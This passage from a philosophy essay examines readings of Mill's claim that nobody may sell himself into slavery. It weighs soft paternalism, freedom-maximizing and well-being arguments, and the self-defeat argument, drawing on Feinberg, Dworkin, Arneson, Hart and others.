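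Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, had already called Feinberg's earlier standard "a very severe hedging" of Mill's ban on paternalism. He set out to defend the ban at full strength, partly by distinguishing a person's autonomy from the amount of freedom he has. Arneson objects that strict standards of voluntariness tend to conflate voluntary choices with rational ones. An official who may not forbid a choice for being foolish can instead call it too foolish to be voluntary and forbid it on that ground. This restricts the person as much as hard paternalism would, and the official also tells him that the choice wasn't his.

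Feinberg was aware of the danger. In one of his examples, Mr Roe asks his doctor for a drug, and the doctor refuses because it will harm him. If Roe replies that the drug is harmless, he is mistaken about a medical fact, and his choice isn't informed. If he says he wants the harm itself, his wish is odd enough to suggest that something is wrong with him, though he might persuade a panel otherwise. But if Roe says the pleasure will be worth the harm, Feinberg finds the case much more troublesome. Roe may have a well-considered philosophy of pleasure, and a state with the power to declare it sick would be bound to misuse that power.

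The steward is in much the same position as the Roe who thinks the pleasure is worth it. He knows the facts, and he gives less weight to his future liberty than most people would.

Raising the standard for more serious harms makes this problem worse, because somebody has to decide how serious a harm slavery is. A penitent who believes that a life of obedience will save his soul may not think it a harm at all. If officials go by their own estimate, they have overruled his before they examine his consent, and Arneson thinks that overriding a person's own view of his good is the essence of paternalism. Feinberg could say that the officials are only being careful, since so much will be lost if they wrongly conclude that the man meant it. That is a good reason to examine the penitent thoroughly, but not to fail him if they find nothing wrong.

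Szerletics also points out that a person can act voluntarily on preferences that are not really his own. A man raised to believe that he was born to serve might sell himself calmly and with full information. If soft paternalists accept his consent, they protect him less than many people would want. If they reject it, they have to judge which upbringings produce genuine preferences, and officials could question almost any choice on those grounds.

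In his later essay on Feinberg, Arneson no longer defends Mill's ban, and argues that no case against hard paternalism succeeds. His earlier complaint still seems right. Anyone who thinks the state should stop the steward for his own good would do better to say so than to pretend that the steward doesn't know what he wants.

### The reading against the tests

The soft-paternalist reading explains why Mill talks about evidence, and why it matters that the slave's position has lost the presumption in its favour. But Mill describes the seller as "voluntarily disposing of his own lot", and doesn't suggest that he is in any of the conditions that would justify holding back a warned traveller at the bridge. And if the seller's consent were worthless, Mill would hardly have needed to add that nobody can be free not to be free.

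The reading fits better with the ban on paternalism. It explains why the law may void the sale even though an official may not stop a man from crossing a bridge he knows is dangerous. The steward is still a problem for the reading, and the reply about general rules solves it only if Mill would have accepted that reply.

Section 10 of the chapter in the *Principles* is the strongest evidence for this reading in Mill's other writings. Near the start of that chapter, Mill describes "a circle around every individual human being" which no government should overstep, so he evidently saw no conflict between respecting that circle and refusing to enforce irrevocable contracts. Ten notes that when Mill admits in this chapter that people misjudge their own need for education, he wants the government to offer schooling that adults are free to refuse. But Szerletics counts Mill's proposals about perpetual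 contracts among those that can amount to hard paternalism. Section 10 doesn't settle the matter, because Mill says there that people are bad judges of the distant future, which is true of careful and well-informed people too.

The reading also explains why Mill thought his reasons applied more widely. The longer an engagement lasts, and the harder it is to leave, the less the original signature proves about the signer's consent. The reading explains less clearly where restricting one's freedom ends and resigning it begins. A baker's promise never to open a shop in Leeds may be as irrevocable as a slave's promise to obey, but nobody would say that the baker had resigned his freedom. A soft paternalist can distinguish the two only by saying that the baker has a much better idea of what he is giving up.

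This reading risks proving too much. Mill says that his remarks about irrevocable engagements are "eminently applicable to marriage", but he doesn't conclude that marriages should be void. He allows the law to refuse its sanction when a person can't be a competent judge of what he is promising. Otherwise the law may uphold the engagement, provided that it makes sure people enter with foresight and gives them some way to obtain a release. A defender of this reading therefore has to explain why the law should refuse to uphold slavery contracts but only regulate marriage and enlistment, even though a recruit of eighteen may know as little about war as the seller knows about slavery.

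Feinberg's argument about mistakes offers an explanation. Most recruits mean to enlist and most couples mean to marry, but the law can presume that most people who offer to sell themselves don't really mean it. This presumption depends, however, on how people happen to behave. In a society where self-sale was a sensible choice, as it may have been for some of the people who gave themselves to Marmoutier, many more of the offers would be voluntary. A soft paternalist there might have to let the panel approve them, unless the state weighed mistakes as unequally as Feinberg does.

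## Reading two: refusing the contract preserves more freedom or well-being

The well-informed steward is a hard case for a soft paternalist because nothing seems to be wrong with his consent. On the freedom-maximizing reading, the contract can be void even if his consent is perfect, because what matters is how much freedom he has under each rule. If the courts enforce the contract, he makes one free choice and then no more. If they refuse, he loses that choice but keeps all the later ones. Santa Clara University's *For Your Own Good* describes this as trading less freedom in the short run for more in the long run.

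Mill's words also allow other versions of the argument, since the "purpose" that the sale defeats may be the man's good rather than his liberty. One could argue that he, or everyone, will live better if the law refuses the contract. All these versions depend on a forecast, so they can fail if it is wrong.

### Dworkin's principle and his second thoughts

Dworkin thinks Mill's point about evidence is partly a mistake. He agrees that a slave's later conduct doesn't show that slavery suits him. But the law is limiting the man's earlier choice to sell himself, which is free, and the man may be right that the contract serves his interests. Dworkin thinks the main reason to refuse the contract is to protect the man's liberty to make future choices. He calls the resulting principle "very narrow": the state may interfere for a person's own good "only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the individual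 in question".

The word "only" makes the principle a necessary condition for justified paternalism, not a sufficient one. "Preserve" suggests that the state may stop a man from losing his freedom, not that it may force him to acquire more. Because the freedom has to belong to "the individual in question", nobody may restrict one person to make another freer.

Later in the same essay, Dworkin moves beyond counting future choices and asks which limits on their own liberty fully rational people would accept, knowing that they are sometimes ignorant or weak-willed. He compares such limits to insurance against decisions that are at once far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Taking up chess is hard to undo, since a keen player won't easily give up the game, but it doesn't put his whole way of life at risk. Selling oneself for life plainly meets all three conditions, provided that the courts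 would enforce the sale.

It is less clear that the insurance argument justifies a complete refusal. For suicide, which is at least as irreversible, Dworkin thinks rational people would accept only a waiting period, or perhaps a meeting with a board that could not forbid it. He also holds that the state must use the least restrictive method available, even if it is expensive. The steward would still sign the contract after any waiting period.

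Dworkin's burden of proof also supports keeping Feinberg's panel. Dworkin says it is "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty", whereas Feinberg would rather wrongly refuse a hundred sellers than wrongly approve one. In the made-up figures for the panel, refusing everyone saved 95 people from a slavery they hadn't really chosen and disappointed 47.5 who had chosen it. That is exactly two to one, the ratio Dworkin accepts.

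By the end of the essay Dworkin is mainly concerned with a person's ability to "rationally consider and carry out his own decisions", which is different from having many decisions to make. He also changed his definition of paternalism, from interference with a person's liberty of action in the essay to interference with his "liberty or autonomy" in the 2002 version that Pérez Salazar quotes. If a man can lose something important when others make a decision for him, even though he has as many options as before, then counting his future options isn't enough to settle whether the law should refuse the contract.

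### Forty years in units

The counting version is still worth testing because it is the simplest and many people find it obvious. Suppose a man has forty years to live and enjoys 4 units of freedom a year, on an invented scale where a year of total slavery scores 0. He can refuse all offers, sell himself for life, or sell himself for five years at a price that buys him land and schooling, after which he enjoys 8 units a year.

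| Choice | Years as a slave | Free years | Units per free year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Slavery for life | 40 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Slavery for five years | 5 | 35 | 8 | 280 |

Refusing the lifelong contract leaves him with 160 more units of freedom than signing it would, which is the result this reading was meant to produce. But refusing the five-year contract leaves him with 120 fewer. On Dworkin's principle, the law has no ground for interfering with the five-year contract, and anyone who only wants the man to have as much freedom as possible should be glad that he signs it.

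The result would hold at a lower price. Five years of slavery breaks even if his later freedom rises from 4 units a year to about 4.6. If it rises to 8, he could serve any term under twenty years and still come out ahead. He could also take a considerable risk that the master will never free him. With a 60% chance of release after five years, and slavery for life otherwise, he can expect 168 units.

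A state that maximized freedom would also have a reason to force a timid man into the five years for his own good. Dworkin can reply that this would increase the man's freedom rather than preserve it. The reply is fair, but it means that a larger total of freedom isn't enough to justify coercion. Something else must explain why the state may coerce a man to protect his future freedom but not to increase it.

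Suppose a parent has three children in slavery, and their master will free all three if the parent takes their place for life. If each of them has forty years at stake, the parent gives up 160 units and the children gain 480. If everyone's freedom counts, the sale produces a net gain of 320 units. Under Dworkin's principle, only the parent's freedom counts, so there is a reason to void the contract. Few people would welcome that result, because the master would then have no reason to free the children.

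The best reply is that the law should also refuse to recognise the children's slavery, so that the parent doesn't have to buy their freedom. This is right in a country that has abolished slavery, but it doesn't help if the children are held in another country where slavery is legal. Whether the parent's contract then looks heroic or void depends on whether freedom should be added up across people.

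### What a unit would measure

There is no agreed way to measure freedom. Options have to count for more when they matter more, and people disagree about what matters. If freedom were just the number of things a person could do, a shop with forty kinds of jam would make its customers freer than one with four, which seems silly. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall asks which range of choice makes a person's life go best and declines to give a formula. In *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, Beaumont explains that the political philosopher Philip Pettit also treats freedom as a matter of degree but bases it on more than the range of a person's choices.

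Judging a lifelong slavery contract doesn't require a precise measure of freedom, because a slave at a master's complete disposal has less freedom than almost any free man on any sensible measure. But Mill thought his reasons also applied to much milder engagements, and the law would need a more precise measure to judge those.

Even a large and certain loss of freedom isn't always a reason to refuse a contract. In the chapter reproduced on The Victorian Web as *Weak Paternalism*, Ten points out that people often accept a net loss of freedom in return for income or comfort, and that Mill never suggests prohibiting such exchanges. A clerk who takes a dull, well-paid post with long hours may never recover the freedom he gives up. Unless the law is to void his contract too, this reading must apply only to losses above some very high threshold, and weighing gains against losses doesn't determine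 where that threshold lies.

### Climbers and heroin

Death ends a person's future choices as surely as slavery does, so a principle that protects future choices seems to cover anything that might kill him. Dworkin admits he finds it hard to draw a line that permits mountaineering, bullfighting and racing cars, but he insists that people may take some very great risks with their own lives.

Counting freedom in units shows why the line is hard to draw. Suppose the man with 160 units ahead of him goes on a climb that kills one climber in a hundred. His expected loss is 1.6 units, or about five months of ordinary freedom. Forbidding the climb also takes some freedom away, so the state should forbid it only if that loss is less than 1.6 units, and the state has no way to tell whether it is.

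A defender can still say that climbing is much less of a threat than slavery, since 1.6 is a hundredth of 160. That justifies treating the two differently if the state acts only on large losses. But it wouldn't protect the freedom of someone who takes a one-in-two risk on a mountain he has dreamed of climbing all his life, even though Mill would presumably let him go after a warning, as he would the man at the bridge.

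Dworkin's own solution is to look at how much the restriction changes the activity. A seat belt hardly changes a drive, whereas a ban on climbing takes away something that may be central to a climber's identity. Ten suspects that this solution reflects what onlookers admire. People who respect mountaineers assume that the benefits of climbing are worth the risk, while people who see no point in driving without a seat belt assume that the driver gets nothing out of it. But some drivers dislike the belt more than these people assume, or care less about the danger. If officials overrule a driver on how much his own comfort matters, they are substituting their values for his, and describing this as preserving his freedom conceals the substitution.

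Drugs seem an easier case, because addiction can damage the ability to choose as well as narrow the range of choices. But Dworkin suggests that heroin might not seriously disrupt the plans of an addict who had a cheap and adequate supply. The case for banning heroin would then depend partly on the effects of the ban itself.

### Regan and the man who never signed

Regan (1983), in *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment*, revised an earlier essay on the justification of paternalism and set out three independent arguments. He says he reached no general conclusion that he is very confident in. Part of his essay belongs with Dworkin's principle. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, cites Regan's essay among works that balance a person's autonomy against her "future ability to choose".

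Regan's earlier essay also contained a stranger argument, which Ten describes and rejects. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may be badly hurt and become more cautious. Regan says that the injured man is then a different person "in the relevant respect", because he would no longer give up his future welfare for a small present pleasure. On this view, riding without a helmet harms someone else, and Mill lets society prevent harm to others. Regan drew on Derek Parfit, who argues in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that different views of personal identity support different moral claims.

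Applied to slavery, the argument would be that a young man who sells himself is selling the obedience of his older self, a different person who never signed. If so, the law isn't paternalistic when it refuses the sale, because it protects the freedom of someone other than the seller.

Some of Ten's objections are weaker when applied to slavery contracts than to helmet laws. He says that the state can't punish the reckless rider without also punishing the innocent selves who share his body, such as the one with promises to keep. Voiding a slavery contract, however, punishes nobody. He also says that a fatal crash leaves no later self to be harmed, so the argument would absurdly justify protecting people from broken legs but not from death. But someone who sells himself into slavery does have a later self, who may regret the sale.

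The argument has more trouble with a contented slave, because if he never changes his mind, then by Regan's test there is no second person and he has harmed only himself. The argument also threatens ordinary contracts, since borrowers change too, and a bank would be collecting from someone who never took out the loan. According to Matsumura's *Binding Future Selves*, courts traditionally treat a person who made an agreement as the same person when they enforce it, even if he has changed his mind. They have made exceptions for certain agreements between intimates, on the ground that the later self deserves protection from the earlier self's choices. A slavery contract might deserve the same exception because it reaches so far into a person's life, but then the reason for voiding it would be its reach rather than the change in the person.

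One can also keep the concern for later selves without claiming that they are literally other people. *How should we treat our future selves?* proposes that a person is obliged to preserve his future agency, meaning the conditions he will need to pursue any principles of action at all. Someone who sells himself for life seems to breach this obligation. But Mill held that society may enforce duties to oneself only if they are also duties to others.

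### The man's good instead of his freedom

If Mill was thinking of the seller's good, the counting problem changes, because freedom then matters for what it does for people. The law can refuse the contract because slavery is bad for the seller.

Fuchs defends this kind of reading in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism* (2001). Critics have said that Mill abandons utilitarianism and treats personal autonomy as the greatest good in itself. They have also found it odd that he condemns the life of a servile wife when he wants the state to be neutral between ways of life. Fuchs replies that Mill is a consistent utilitarian who sees a conceptual link between autonomy and utility, and uses "autonomy" in at least three senses without saying so. On this account, the same concern for utility supports both Mill's general ban on paternalism and his exceptions to it, including his view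 of slavery contracts.

Separating the senses of "autonomy" could help. The word can mean making a particular decision for oneself, having the kind of character that can run a life, or having the legal freedom to do so. A critic who doesn't separate these will think that Mill protects autonomy in one passage and overrides it in another. A utilitarian can say that Mill lets the law refuse to recognize one decision because so much of a person's well-being depends on the capacities he would otherwise stop using.

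Mill's *Principles* supports the claim about capacities. In a passage Ten quotes, Mill writes that preventing someone from acting on his own judgement always tends to "starve the development" of his faculties, and that legal restraint his conscience doesn't accept has something of "the degradation of slavery" in it. Slavery would do this to a far greater degree than an ordinary law, because a master can restrain a slave every day for life.

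Mill also distrusted promises of kind treatment. Pérez Salazar describes Mill's hostile 1845 review of a book arguing that the rich should look after the poor. Mill answered that nobody had ever been made to support others without receiving nearly absolute power over them, and cited Russian serfdom and West Indian slavery. The steward may know his master well, but the master can go bankrupt or bequeath him to a cruel nephew.

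A utilitarian has good reason to expect lifelong slavery to go badly. This reading can also explain why Mill would leave a servile wife alone if she chose to stay. Forcing her to live differently would probably hurt her, whereas refusing to enforce a slavery contract leaves a willing slave free to keep serving.

The problem with this reading, as Dworkin pointed out, is that an argument from consequences supports only a presumption against paternalism, not Mill's absolute ban. If officials could show that some other choice nearly always ruined people, and that they could discourage it with few drawbacks, the same reasoning would let them do so. Pope, who defends hard paternalism, thinks the appeal to freedom has the same problem, because a person's future ability to choose is part of her good.

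### Promises that are not for the public good

A third version does not rely on the seller's interests. In the *Principles*, just before he mentions the slavery contract, Mill says that it is "not for the public good" for people to be able to bind themselves by some promises. Pérez Salazar builds an argument on this remark. For Mill, property rights exist because they are useful to society, and human beings are among the things "in which no proprietary rights ought to exist at all". On this view, the debate about paternalism addresses the wrong question, because Mill was considering whether society should enforce the property right that the contract creates. Society may refuse to enforce that right even if the underlying conduct is legal, as with gambling debts in places where gambling is allowed.

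Pérez Salazar names two kinds of harm to others. First, servile labour distorts the market for free labour, which is inefficient and unjust to the workers who compete with servile labour. Second, having such power over another person is bad for the master. In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill says that a husband's almost unlimited power over his wife encourages a selfishness he would have to restrain anywhere else. Temporary slavery also causes these harms, so Pérez Salazar objects to Ten's emphasis on permanence. His version of the argument would void the five-year contract that scored 280 units, and it fits Mill's opposition to coolie contracts, which were for a fixed term.

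However, one steward's sale has almost no effect on anyone's wages. The effect would be serious only if many people sold themselves, so we would have to refuse his contract because of what the general practice would do. Laws often work this way, as when a park forbids each visitor to pick even one flower. But Mill wants society to tolerate vague and distant harms for the sake of freedom, and he doesn't protect workers from losing out in fair competition. The damage to the master's character is his own concern unless it leads him to mistreat other people.

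Mill's wording is also a problem for the public-good version of the argument. The *Principles* leaves open whether the slavery contract is void for the promiser's sake or for the state's, but *On Liberty* presents the contract as an injury to the person who makes it. Mill doesn't give the public-good argument there, though it may be the best one for the rule.

### More options, less authority

In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson objects to the very idea of trading a present choice for future ones. He distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, a person's right to make voluntary decisions about his own affairs and take responsibility for the results. Paternalism may give a person more freedom later, but it takes away his autonomy because someone else makes a decision that was his to make.

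Suppose a guardian invests a grown man's wages, chooses his career and sends him to parties where he will meet useful people. At fifty the man has twice as many options as he would have found for himself. He may be grateful, but he hasn't been in charge of his life. Feinberg took the same view in *Harm to Self*. Pope quotes him as saying that interference for the sake of a person's "future options" is still "a violation of his personal sovereignty".

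One reply is that a slave has even less authority over his life than a man with a guardian, so if such authority is what matters, the law can protect forty years of it by overruling one decision. This reply treats authority as another quantity to be maximized, while Arneson and Feinberg think of it as a right. A right to decide whom to marry would give a person little protection if officials could set it aside whenever doing so would leave her with more decisions later.

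A better answer is that a court that voids the contract, unlike the guardian, makes no further decisions for the man. He does lose real authority, because he can't bind himself, but no milder rule would preserve his ability to leave. Arneson's objection therefore shows that the seller's later options don't make up for this loss, but it doesn't show that the law should never impose it.

### Sneddon's deep autonomy

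Sneddon agrees with Dworkin that the law should refuse the contract but thinks Dworkin has picked the wrong value. Freedom is useful because it serves autonomy, which has two kinds. A person has shallow autonomy when he does what he wants and also wants to have that want, as when he drinks coffee and is happy to like it. Deep autonomy, or self-rule, involves reflecting on which desires are worth having and what values should shape his life, and then living accordingly. The two can diverge. A patient who lets her doctor make the medical decisions gives up some choices, perhaps because good health will help her carry out her plans. When the two conflict, Sneddon thinks deep autonomy matters more.

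Sneddon's argument against self-sale depends on moral status rather than counting. Every normal adult has the mental capacities for self-rule, and these give him a right to it. Slavery is unjust because master and slave have the same capacities but only the master has the right. A man who sells himself tries to give up the right while keeping the capacities. Sneddon thinks this is impossible, since a person's moral status can't change unless the facts on which it rests change too. He adds that there is something deeply respectful about freeing a slave on his deathbed. The counting version would give this act almost no value, so it leaves out the respect that the act shows.

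This explains why five years of slavery could be wrong even if the slave ends up with more freedom. But the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Unlike other people, the seller has consented, and consent often changes what people may do to one another. A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to it but not one who hasn't, even if both have the same capacities. Sneddon would have to say that consent can't remove the right to self-rule, and a defender of the steward will ask for a justification.

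Sneddon's view also allows more paternalism than Mill did. He accepts suicide, which a person can choose after deep reflection and which destroys the capacities along with the right. But he supports laws requiring helmets and seat belts, because accidents close off kinds of life without being part of anyone's plan. The man in Mill's example who has been warned that a bridge is unsafe doesn't plan to fall either. If the law may protect people from accidents they have knowingly risked, it may stop him from crossing, which Mill says it may not do.

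### What the tests leave standing

The freedom version explains very well why Mill says that the seller "foregoes any future use" of his liberty and so defeats the purpose of leaving him free. Mill's remark that a man's good is usually best served by letting him pursue it in his own way supports the well-being version. Neither version depends on the seller being confused, which fits Mill's description of the sale as voluntary.

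This reading is much harder to reconcile with Mill's ban on paternalism. If the law may void the steward's contract because he will be freer or happier without it, then an official with good statistics may stop the warned man at the bridge for the same reason. A defender can reply that voiding a contract is milder than physically restraining someone, and that slavery is far worse for a person than a small risk of falling. Both points make the exception easier to accept, but Mill stated the rule without exceptions. Only the public-good version is clearly free of paternalism, and accepting it means setting aside Mill's statement that the contract injures the seller.

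The versions of this reading fit Mill's other writings differently. His worry in the *Principles* about irrevocable decisions supports a concern for later choices. His letter on coolie labour is hard to explain if only the worker's freedom counts, since a fixed term abroad might leave him with more of it, yet Mill wanted to punish people for making such contracts. The letter fits easily with Pérez Salazar's argument.

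This reading explains why Mill's reasons apply beyond slavery, because every long engagement uses up future choices. For the same reason, it sets no clear limit on where they apply. On this reading, slavery is much worse than the clerk's job, but only in degree. Mill, however, distinguishes between restricting one's freedom, which life constantly requires, and resigning it, which life does not require. No particular amount of lost freedom turns restriction into resignation. Mill also would not have needed to say that nobody can be "free not to be free" if he meant only that the seller would have been freer without the sale.

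## Reading three: a right to freedom cannot include a right to give it up

The self-defeat reading relies mainly on the two sentences that end Mill's case. Mill writes that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free" and that "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Neither sentence mentions the seller's state of mind or how his life will go. If Mill's argument rests on them, the well-informed steward's contract is void for the same reason as a desperate man's. *Freedom Not to be Free* (Archard, 1990), an article devoted to the slavery contract, takes its title from Mill's phrase.

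Read by themselves, the two sentences seem to make a point about logic. In this logical form of the reading, a freedom to end one's own freedom is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, so nobody can have it. But a few lines earlier Mill says that the seller "defeats, in his own case, the very purpose" of leaving him free to dispose of himself. This suggests a purposive form of the argument, in which a permission exists for some purpose and doesn't cover using it to defeat that purpose.

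### Is a freedom to end one's freedom a contradiction?

The logical version of the argument would settle the matter if it worked, but it fails because a person can be free at one time and a slave at another. A man who signs the contract on Monday and starts work on Tuesday is free on Monday and a slave on Tuesday, so he is never both at once. Similarly, a bachelor can marry even though nobody can be a married bachelor, and he can do so only because he is single beforehand.

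Mill writes that a person who sells himself into slavery "abdicates" his liberty. When Edward VIII abdicated the British throne in 1936, his last act as king was to assent to the Act of Parliament that ended his reign, and his assent was valid because he was still king when he gave it.

Someone who sells himself into slavery on Monday asks others to respect that day's decision and to ignore what he decides from Tuesday onwards. The request may be foolish, but it is consistent, and anyone who makes an irrevocable gift asks for much the same thing with regard to the gift. The sale can still seem to contradict itself, like saying aloud "I am not speaking", if the dates are left out and the seller is described as asking everyone to respect his decision that nobody need respect his decisions any more.

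The claim that it is "not freedom" to be allowed to sell oneself is also hard to reconcile with Mill's account of freedom. Lovett takes him to hold the negative conception of liberty, on which a person is free to the extent that other people don't interfere with him. In the bridge example, Mill says that liberty "consists in doing what one desires". If the steward wants to sell himself and the law lets him, he is doing what he desires. Being allowed to do this is therefore a freedom, even though he may lose all his later freedoms by using it.

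A defender could reply that the steward is asking for a legal power rather than a freedom, since he wants the courts to bind him and not just leave him alone. This may be right, but people also use legal powers when they make a will or sign a lease, and neither act is contradictory.

### The owner who gives everything away

Slavery contracts are a particular problem for libertarians. Long points out in *Slavery contracts and inalienable rights* that libertarians want the greatest possible liberty for everyone but also hold that each person owns himself. An owner may sell what he owns, so a man may apparently sell himself, and a court may enforce the sale if he changes his mind. Long reports that libertarians disagree about this and that the American philosopher Robert Nozick accepted slavery contracts in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

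Mill never says that a man owns himself, so he doesn't have to accept the libertarian's starting point. But the comparison with property still weakens the logic of his argument. A rich man who gives his entire fortune to a hospital is using his right to spend it, and afterwards he can never spend any of it again. If a right to property can include a right to end up with nothing, then a right to freedom could in principle include a right to give it up.

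The usual answer is that a person cannot hand himself over to someone else as he could a fortune. Ellerman (2024) reviews a long line of arguments for permitting servitude to which people genuinely consent, and counters them with the theory of inalienable rights developed between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also uses the theory to explain why democratic countries abolished coverture, under which marriage merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's, even though women had consented to it.

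In one simple version of the theory, a man who sells himself into slavery can give his master obedience but cannot hand over his will. Unlike a donor, who can part with his fortune, he cannot separate himself from what he has sold. He still decides whether to lift each sack he is told to lift, and if he robs a house on his master's orders, he is still a robber.

A man can't hand over his will, but this shows only that a contract to transfer it describes the transaction badly. The parties could instead write a promise of lifelong obedience, with a clause entitling the master to have the man brought back if he leaves. Such arrangements are possible, since courts and officials enforced them for thousands of years. A labourer can't hand over his will for an afternoon either, so unless his contract is also void, there must be some further reason to treat the slave's differently.

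### Hart's two kinds of power

Theologians have long argued about whether an all-powerful God could make himself less than all-powerful, and lawyers have the same problem with sovereign parliaments. Hart's proposed solution, as Suber explains in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, was to separate two meanings of "omnipotence". A being with continuing omnipotence can do anything at any time, except permanently reduce its own power. A being with self-embracing omnipotence can also permanently reduce its own power, perhaps in its first act, but once it does, it is no longer omnipotent.

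According to Suber, the philosopher J. L. Mackie had already drawn a very similar distinction in 1955 between unlimited power to make laws about conduct and unlimited power to make laws about other laws. Mackie concluded that a sovereign can consistently have either power, or both for the time being. The contradiction arises only from claiming both that today's sovereign can limit its successors and that every later sovereign will be unlimited.

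The distinction also works for one man's power over his own life:

| | Continuing power | Self-embracing power |
|---|---|---|
| Can he bind himself for life on Monday? | No | Yes |
| If he agrees to slavery on Monday, can he leave on Tuesday? | Yes | No |
| What does he lack? | The ability to commit himself for good | Any guarantee that he will stay free |

Each column is consistent. "Free not to be free" is a contradiction only if it means that a man can bind himself for good and still be able to leave. The steward is asking for the self-embracing power, which would let him bind himself for good but not leave afterwards. The law Mill describes gives him only the continuing one.

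Suber denies that Hart and Mackie have resolved the paradox. He tests their solution on the assumption that a new rule must follow from the rule that authorized it, as a conclusion follows from its premises. If the old rule permitted something and the new one forbids it, the conclusion contradicts a premise. He argues that the old rule's authorization of the change doesn't help, because authority can make an inconsistency lawful but can't remove it. A self-embracing power therefore remains contradictory in formal logic, although Suber accepts that it makes sense in a legal system where only following the right procedure counts.

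This test is too strict to support the logical form of the argument. Suber finds the same inconsistency in a continuing power, for example when a rule for amending a constitution adds a second method of amendment and so permits what it used to forbid. By that standard, a man who promises to sell his horse to one neighbour, and so may no longer sell it to another, has also derived a prohibition from a permission. If this is a contradiction, ordinary promises involve it too, so it is no reason to single out slavery.

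The choice of which power a man should have therefore has to rest on something other than logic. For a legal system, Hart thought this was a question of fact. According to Suber's *Hart's Theory of Acceptance*, Hart took a system's ultimate rule to be whatever its officials actually accept and use as the test of what is law. Mill reports a practice of this kind when he says that neither the law nor public opinion would enforce a slavery contract. But Suber complains that Hart stops once he finds that a rule is accepted, without asking whether it is acceptable. Mill has to answer that question too, because he wants to justify the rule.

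Counting freedoms won't answer the question, because a man with the continuing power can change his mind on more occasions, while a man with the self-embracing power has the extra option of giving up his freedom on every occasion until he uses it.

Mill also can't hold that a man must always keep full power over himself, because that would rule out every binding contract. A tenant who signs a five-year lease has less power over his affairs the next day, and he can't get it back just by changing his mind. Mill thinks people should generally keep their engagements, so he needs to explain why a man may bind himself in many ways but not as a slave.

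### What the permission is for

The purposive form offers such a reason. Suppose a university leaves its professors free to choose their research topics so that they will think independently. One professor signs an agreement that lets a donor choose all her topics until she retires. A few years later she wants to work on something else, and the donor asks the university to stop her. The university can refuse, and nobody can reasonably say that refusing violates her academic freedom. She had that freedom so that she would choose her own topics, and the agreement would stop her from choosing them. The university doesn't need to show that the donor's topics are dull or that she signed in a hurry. She can still follow the donor's suggestions if she likes them.

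Applied to the slavery contract, the argument has four steps:

1. Society leaves a man free to dispose of himself so that he can direct his own life.
2. A permission that exists for a purpose doesn't cover an act that puts an end to that purpose.
3. By selling himself, a man puts an end to his directing his own life.
4. So the permission doesn't cover the sale.

The freedom-maximizing reading starts from the same sentence about purpose, but it requires comparing how much freedom the man would have under each rule. The purposive form requires no such comparison. If a sale would defeat the purpose of the permission, it remains unacceptable even if the price would buy more freedom for somebody else. Mill's phrase "in his own case" fits this well, since the parent who sells himself to free three children still gives up the direction of his own life.

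People may doubt the second step, because Mill protects many acts that do nothing for the purpose of liberty. If that purpose is to let adults develop their characters, a man who gets drunk every evening is wasting his freedom. Yet Mill says that ordinary drunkenness is not a fit subject for the law. The drinker will still have his freedom the next day. The second step must therefore apply only to acts that end the purpose, and defenders have to read "end" strictly. Otherwise an official could decide that the drinker had ended his development too.

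The first step is even more open to dispute, because someone has to say what the purpose is. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart gives the example of a town that bans vehicles from its park for the sake of peace and quiet, and a child who then arrives with an electric toy car. Hart thinks the aim of the rule doesn't settle the case, because the people who made it never considered how much quiet they would give up for the children's pleasure. They have to choose, and by choosing they make their aim more definite.

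The steward raises a similar question about liberty. He can say that society left him free so that he could live as he chose, and he has chosen to live as a slave. Mill can reply that the purpose was to let him go on choosing. The two accounts have the same implications for almost everything people do, so we usually don't need to decide between them.

Mill's text better supports the view that the purpose of liberty is to let a person go on choosing. He objects that the seller gives up "any future use" of his liberty, and in his chapter on individuality he values people's development of their own characters, which takes a lifetime. If the purpose is instead the man's good, the steward might achieve it as a slave, and the argument would need the same forecasts as the well-being version of the previous reading.

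So the purposive form is a separate reading only if the purpose of liberty is for each adult to direct his own life. That is a claim about value, which a utilitarian like Mill has to defend by showing that people live better when they direct their own lives. The steward can reject it without contradicting himself, so logic alone cannot settle his disagreement with Mill.

### Suicide

A man who kills himself also gives up every future use of his liberty. If that is reason enough not to protect a slavery contract, it seems to be reason enough not to protect suicide. Doerflinger accepts this conclusion and uses it against assisted suicide. As Sneddon reports, he expects opponents to say that a dead man, unlike a slave, doesn't live on with less freedom. Doerflinger answers that anyone who thinks a slave is worse off than a corpse must value a little freedom less than none, which is a strange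 view for someone who claims to prize freedom.

This answer is wrong to count a dead man as unfree. He no longer owns anything either, but that doesn't make him poor. If liberty means not suffering interference from other people, only someone they can interfere with can be free or unfree.

The slave, however, is still a person with a will of his own. He may later want to leave, and if the contract is valid, the master can have him brought back. A man who has killed himself has no later will to override. Mill's wording supports this distinction. He says that the seller is "thenceforth in a position" that no longer has a presumption in its favour, whereas a dead man is not in any position. Sneddon adds that a right to shape one's life is not also a duty to go on living it.

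There is a difficulty with relying on the slave's later will. Terry Kogan, who adopted Regan's idea of later selves, concluded that suicide is purely self-regarding because it leaves no later self to protect. As Ten points out, a crash that damages a driver's brain so badly that he can no longer form plans would then also be purely self-regarding.

Suppose the buyer insists that the steward have a brain operation that will make him content to obey for the rest of his life. The steward will never want to leave, so nobody will ever override his will. If overriding his later will were the whole objection, this sale would be less troubling than an ordinary one, but most people would find it much worse.

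The defender can deal with both cases by saying more carefully that society leaves a man free so that, for as long as he lives, he directs his own life and nobody else takes it over. Both the ordinary slave and the contented one have given this up, but the suicide has not. Sneddon quotes another opponent of euthanasia, Daniel Callahan, who also thinks it matters that a slave gives his life and fate over to someone else. But a critic could fairly complain that the defender has adjusted the purpose to get the answers he wanted. The new version also moves the objection away from Mill's remark about "any future use" of liberty, which applies equally to suicide and slavery.

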